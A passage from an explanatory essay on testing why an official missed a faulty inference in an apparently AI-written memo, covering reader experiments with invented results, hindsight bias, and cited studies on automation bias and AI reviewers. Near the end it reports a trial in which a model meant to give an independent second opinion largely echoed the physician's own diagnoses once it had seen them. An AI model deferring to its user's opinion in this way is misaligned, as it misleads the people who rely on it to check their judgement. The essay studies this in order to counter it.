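If the official did look at the table, or if the auditor thinks the memo discouraged her from looking, he can test the text. He needs readers with training similar to hers who haven't heard about the case. Each reads one version of the memo, with the same time limit and the same decision to make as the official had, and then says what, if anything, is wrong with it.

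| Version | What changes | Route it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | None |
| Bare claim | Only the conclusion and the table remain | All of them together |
| Plain prose | The same points in the same order, as rough notes | Fluent prose |
| No citations or author | The references and the epidemiologist's name are gone | Signs of expertise |
| Shorter explanation | The paragraphs on why reminders work are gone | Explanations and length |
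| Opposite frame | The memo opens with the equal fall at the other clinics | Framing |

As in any test of one feature at a time, he also needs all six versions of a sound memo, made by changing the table to support the conclusion. The results below are invented and assume 100 readers for each version of each memo.

| Version | Found the error in the flawed memo | Accepted the flawed memo | Accepted the sound memo | d′ |
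|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25% | 70% | 85% | 0.51 |
| Bare claim | 60% | 35% | 80% | 1.23 |
| Plain prose | 27% | 68% | 84% | 0.53 |
| No citations or author | 26% | 50% | 69% | 0.50 |
| Shorter explanation | 45% | 50% | 84% | 0.99 |
| Opposite frame | 52% | 42% | 80% | 1.04 |

These readers can find the error when they see the bare claim, so something in the original keeps many of them from finding it. Plain prose hardly helps them detect it. The 95% confidence interval for its effect on detection runs from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 14, so fluency may have played a small part but probably wasn't the main cause.

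Removing the citations and the author's name reduced acceptance of the flawed memo from 70% to 50%, but readers also accepted fewer sound memos, and almost none of the extra rejections came with the right reason. The citations and name had made people readier to accept the memo without hiding its error. An auditor who counts only acceptances of the flawed memo would mistake their removal for a success. The shorter explanation and the opposite frame both helped people find the error, and led them to reject few additional sound memos.

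The full test takes 1,200 readers, more than any county could recruit. A smaller first step is to show 30 people the original flawed memo and another 30 the bare claim. That is enough people to detect a difference of 25% versus 60%, but not one much smaller. If the bare claim doesn't help, testing the other four versions probably isn't worthwhile.

A single text is enough because the auditor wants to explain this memo, not AI-written memos in general. He would still need to test the result before applying it to the county's next memo.

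### When several versions help

The shorter explanation and the opposite frame may both have helped by showing readers the comparison before they ran out of time. Cutting the explanation moved the table from page five to page two, and the opposite frame put the table's main finding at the top. The two changes might also have helped for different reasons. Perhaps the long explanation had satisfied readers, and the original opening had pointed them towards the wrong comparison.

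To test whether the shorter version helped because of where the table appeared, the auditor can keep the long explanation and move only the table to page two. If detection rises from 25% to about 45%, the table's position explains the benefit, and the content of the long explanation did little harm.

He can also make both changes at once. The shorter explanation raised detection by 20 points and the opposite frame raised it by 27, so detection should reach 72% if the effects are separate and add up. If it reaches only 55%, the two changes probably address the same problem. This reasoning is rough because detection can't exceed 100% and some readers will miss the error in any version.

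Suppose the bare claim raises detection to 60%, but each of the other versions leaves it near 25%. One or more of the routes may still be responsible, because the features left in each version may be enough to hide the error. The auditor should then start from the bare claim and add one feature at a time to see which ones lower detection.

### When no version helps

Suppose 12% of readers find the error in the original and between 10% and 15% find it in every other version, including the bare claim. The writing is then unlikely to be the cause. The auditor should next ask a new group to look for an error. If 14% find it, the error is hard for people with this training to find, and the auditor can test whether specialists do better. If 60% find it, the more likely cause is readers' habit of not checking.

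If 75% of fresh readers find the error in the original, there is little about the text to explain. Even good readers miss some errors, and inquiries examine only the ones they miss. An office that receives 40 flawed memos a year and catches 75% of them will still approve ten. An auditor who picks one of those ten may look for a special cause when the official who approved it was only tired or unlucky.

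### How hindsight misleads

The auditor has known about the table from the start, so the error seems obvious to him, an effect psychologists call *hindsight bias*. He may then blame carelessness for a mistake most people would have made. Someone who knows where the error is may also spoil the test by writing a "plain" version that draws attention to it. Someone who hasn't been told about the error should write the versions, and someone who has should check them.

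An investigator can measure hindsight bias by asking colleagues who know about the error to guess what share of readers would find it, then testing readers who haven't been told. If the colleagues guess 85% and only 25% of those readers find it, the claim that "anyone could have seen it" is wrong, and the investigator shouldn't base a disciplinary report on it.

The official's own account has a similar weakness. Once she learns that the epidemiologist never read the memo, she may say that his name reassured her. That could be true, or it could just be the explanation that now seems most sensible. In the invented results, readers who didn't see his name were no better at finding the error.

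The outcome can mislead him too. The memo's inference was faulty when she approved it, and would still have been faulty if missed appointments had happened to fall the next year. An office that investigates only failed programmes will overlook bad analysis when the programme happens to succeed, and may blame sound analysis for bad luck.

### Remedies as further tests

When the county tries a remedy to prevent the next mistake, the result can also provide evidence about the cause of the last one. This evidence is indirect, because a remedy may work without addressing the original cause. For example, a note saying "compare the two rows on page five" would help nearly everyone, whatever had kept them from comparing the rows before.

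General warnings are a poor remedy. Blanchard and colleagues report that the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" made no difference to how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail did help people in three other kinds of task. If a targeted warning such as "this model often ignores comparison groups" raises detection and a general one doesn't, readers probably could have found the error but didn't know what to look for. If links to sources raise detection, that suggests checking had been too slow. Such links helped people in the experiment by Kim and colleagues.

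Another remedy is to have the model argue both sides. Si and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong*, had 80 crowdworkers judge factual claims. People who read a model's explanation relied on it too much when it was wrong. Reading explanations both for and against the claim reduced this over-reliance, but didn't make people significantly more accurate than those who used a search engine.

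If giving readers a case for and against the reminders helps them find the memo's faulty inference, the memo's one-sidedness is a plausible cause. But the case against may mention the other clinics, which would give readers the answer. The auditor can write a second version that argues against the reminders only on cost and patients' complaints. If that version also helps, hearing any opposition probably made readers more critical.

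### Answering before reading the model's answer

A reader can also commit to an answer before she sees the model's, so that her own reasoning has a chance to develop before the memo influences it. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders with 70 American physicians and a customised version of GPT-4. Some saw the model's analysis first, while others gave their own diagnosis, then saw the model's and could revise.

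| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources only | 75% |
| Physicians who answered first | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the model's analysis first | 85% |
| The model alone | 87% |

The difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6 points). But physicians who saw the model's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, a statistically significant difference. So the trial doesn't support answering first as a way to improve overall accuracy.

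The study is a weak test of whether answering first helps people resist errors, though. The model was usually right and the researchers planted no mistakes, so physicians gained by deferring to it. Among those who answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after they saw the model's analysis. The 12 declines suggest that answering first doesn't fully protect people from bad advice.

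For the reminder memo, the auditor could ask one group of readers to spend five minutes, before reading it, writing down what evidence would show that reminders work. A second group would spend five minutes writing about the programme's cost, so that both groups had thought about reminders for equally long. If the first group finds the error more often, the memo had probably been replacing readers' own thinking about evidence.

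Something like this may have happened in a case where scrutiny worked. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished NeurIPS work. The agents did all the engineering. The people who had originally worked on the questions judged the two results and rejected both.

Unlike most officials, these readers had already spent a long time on the same question and knew what a good answer required. But there were only two cases, and they don't show whether the readers' expertise, earlier work or care made the difference. They also don't show how many sound results these readers would have rejected. Researchers may be hard on any approach that differs from their own, so a test of how well they tell good work from bad would need to include good work by other people.

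### A second model as the reviewer

The county could have another model review each memo before an official sees it. The closest evidence comes from *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the trial that gave 72 physicians some wrong recommendations from ChatGPT. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and a rating averaged across three models from different families. That half scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

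The trial tested the benchmark figure and the ratings together, so either could account for the improvement. It also provides little evidence about why the other physicians went wrong, because a red light on a doubtful recommendation would help both readers who hadn't checked it and readers whom a good explanation had persuaded.

A model reviewer may respond to some of the same cues as people, but not necessarily to the same degree. In the experiments described earlier, labels naming a human author barely affected three models, while wording outcomes as gains or losses strongly affected two others. Everett and colleagues found that a model can also be influenced by the opinion of the person asking, in their case a physician. They told their model to analyse each case independently, but its second opinion was much less independent than it appeared. In a sample of cases, its list included all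 three of the physician's diagnoses about 3% of the time when it answered first, and 48% of the time when it had already seen the physician's answer.

So the county shouldn't tell the reviewing model that the official is inclined to approve the memo. It would be better to give the model only the clinics' figures, ask what they show, and compare its answer with the memo's conclusion. The auditor can also have the model review all six versions of the memo, many times each, at little cost. If it finds the error in 90% of runs with the bare claim and 40% with the original, something in the original text makes the model miss the error too. The result would apply only to that model, because repeated runs aren't independent reviewers.

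Even with a good reviewer, people can fall back into the habit of not checking. Suppose 5 in every 100 memos are flawed, and the reviewing model flags 80% of the flawed ones and 20% of the sound ones. It will flag 4 flawed memos and 19 sound ones, so only about one warning in six will be right. An official who learns this from experience may start ignoring the warnings. If each warning gives the place to look, such as the second row of the table on page five, she can dismiss a false one in seconds.
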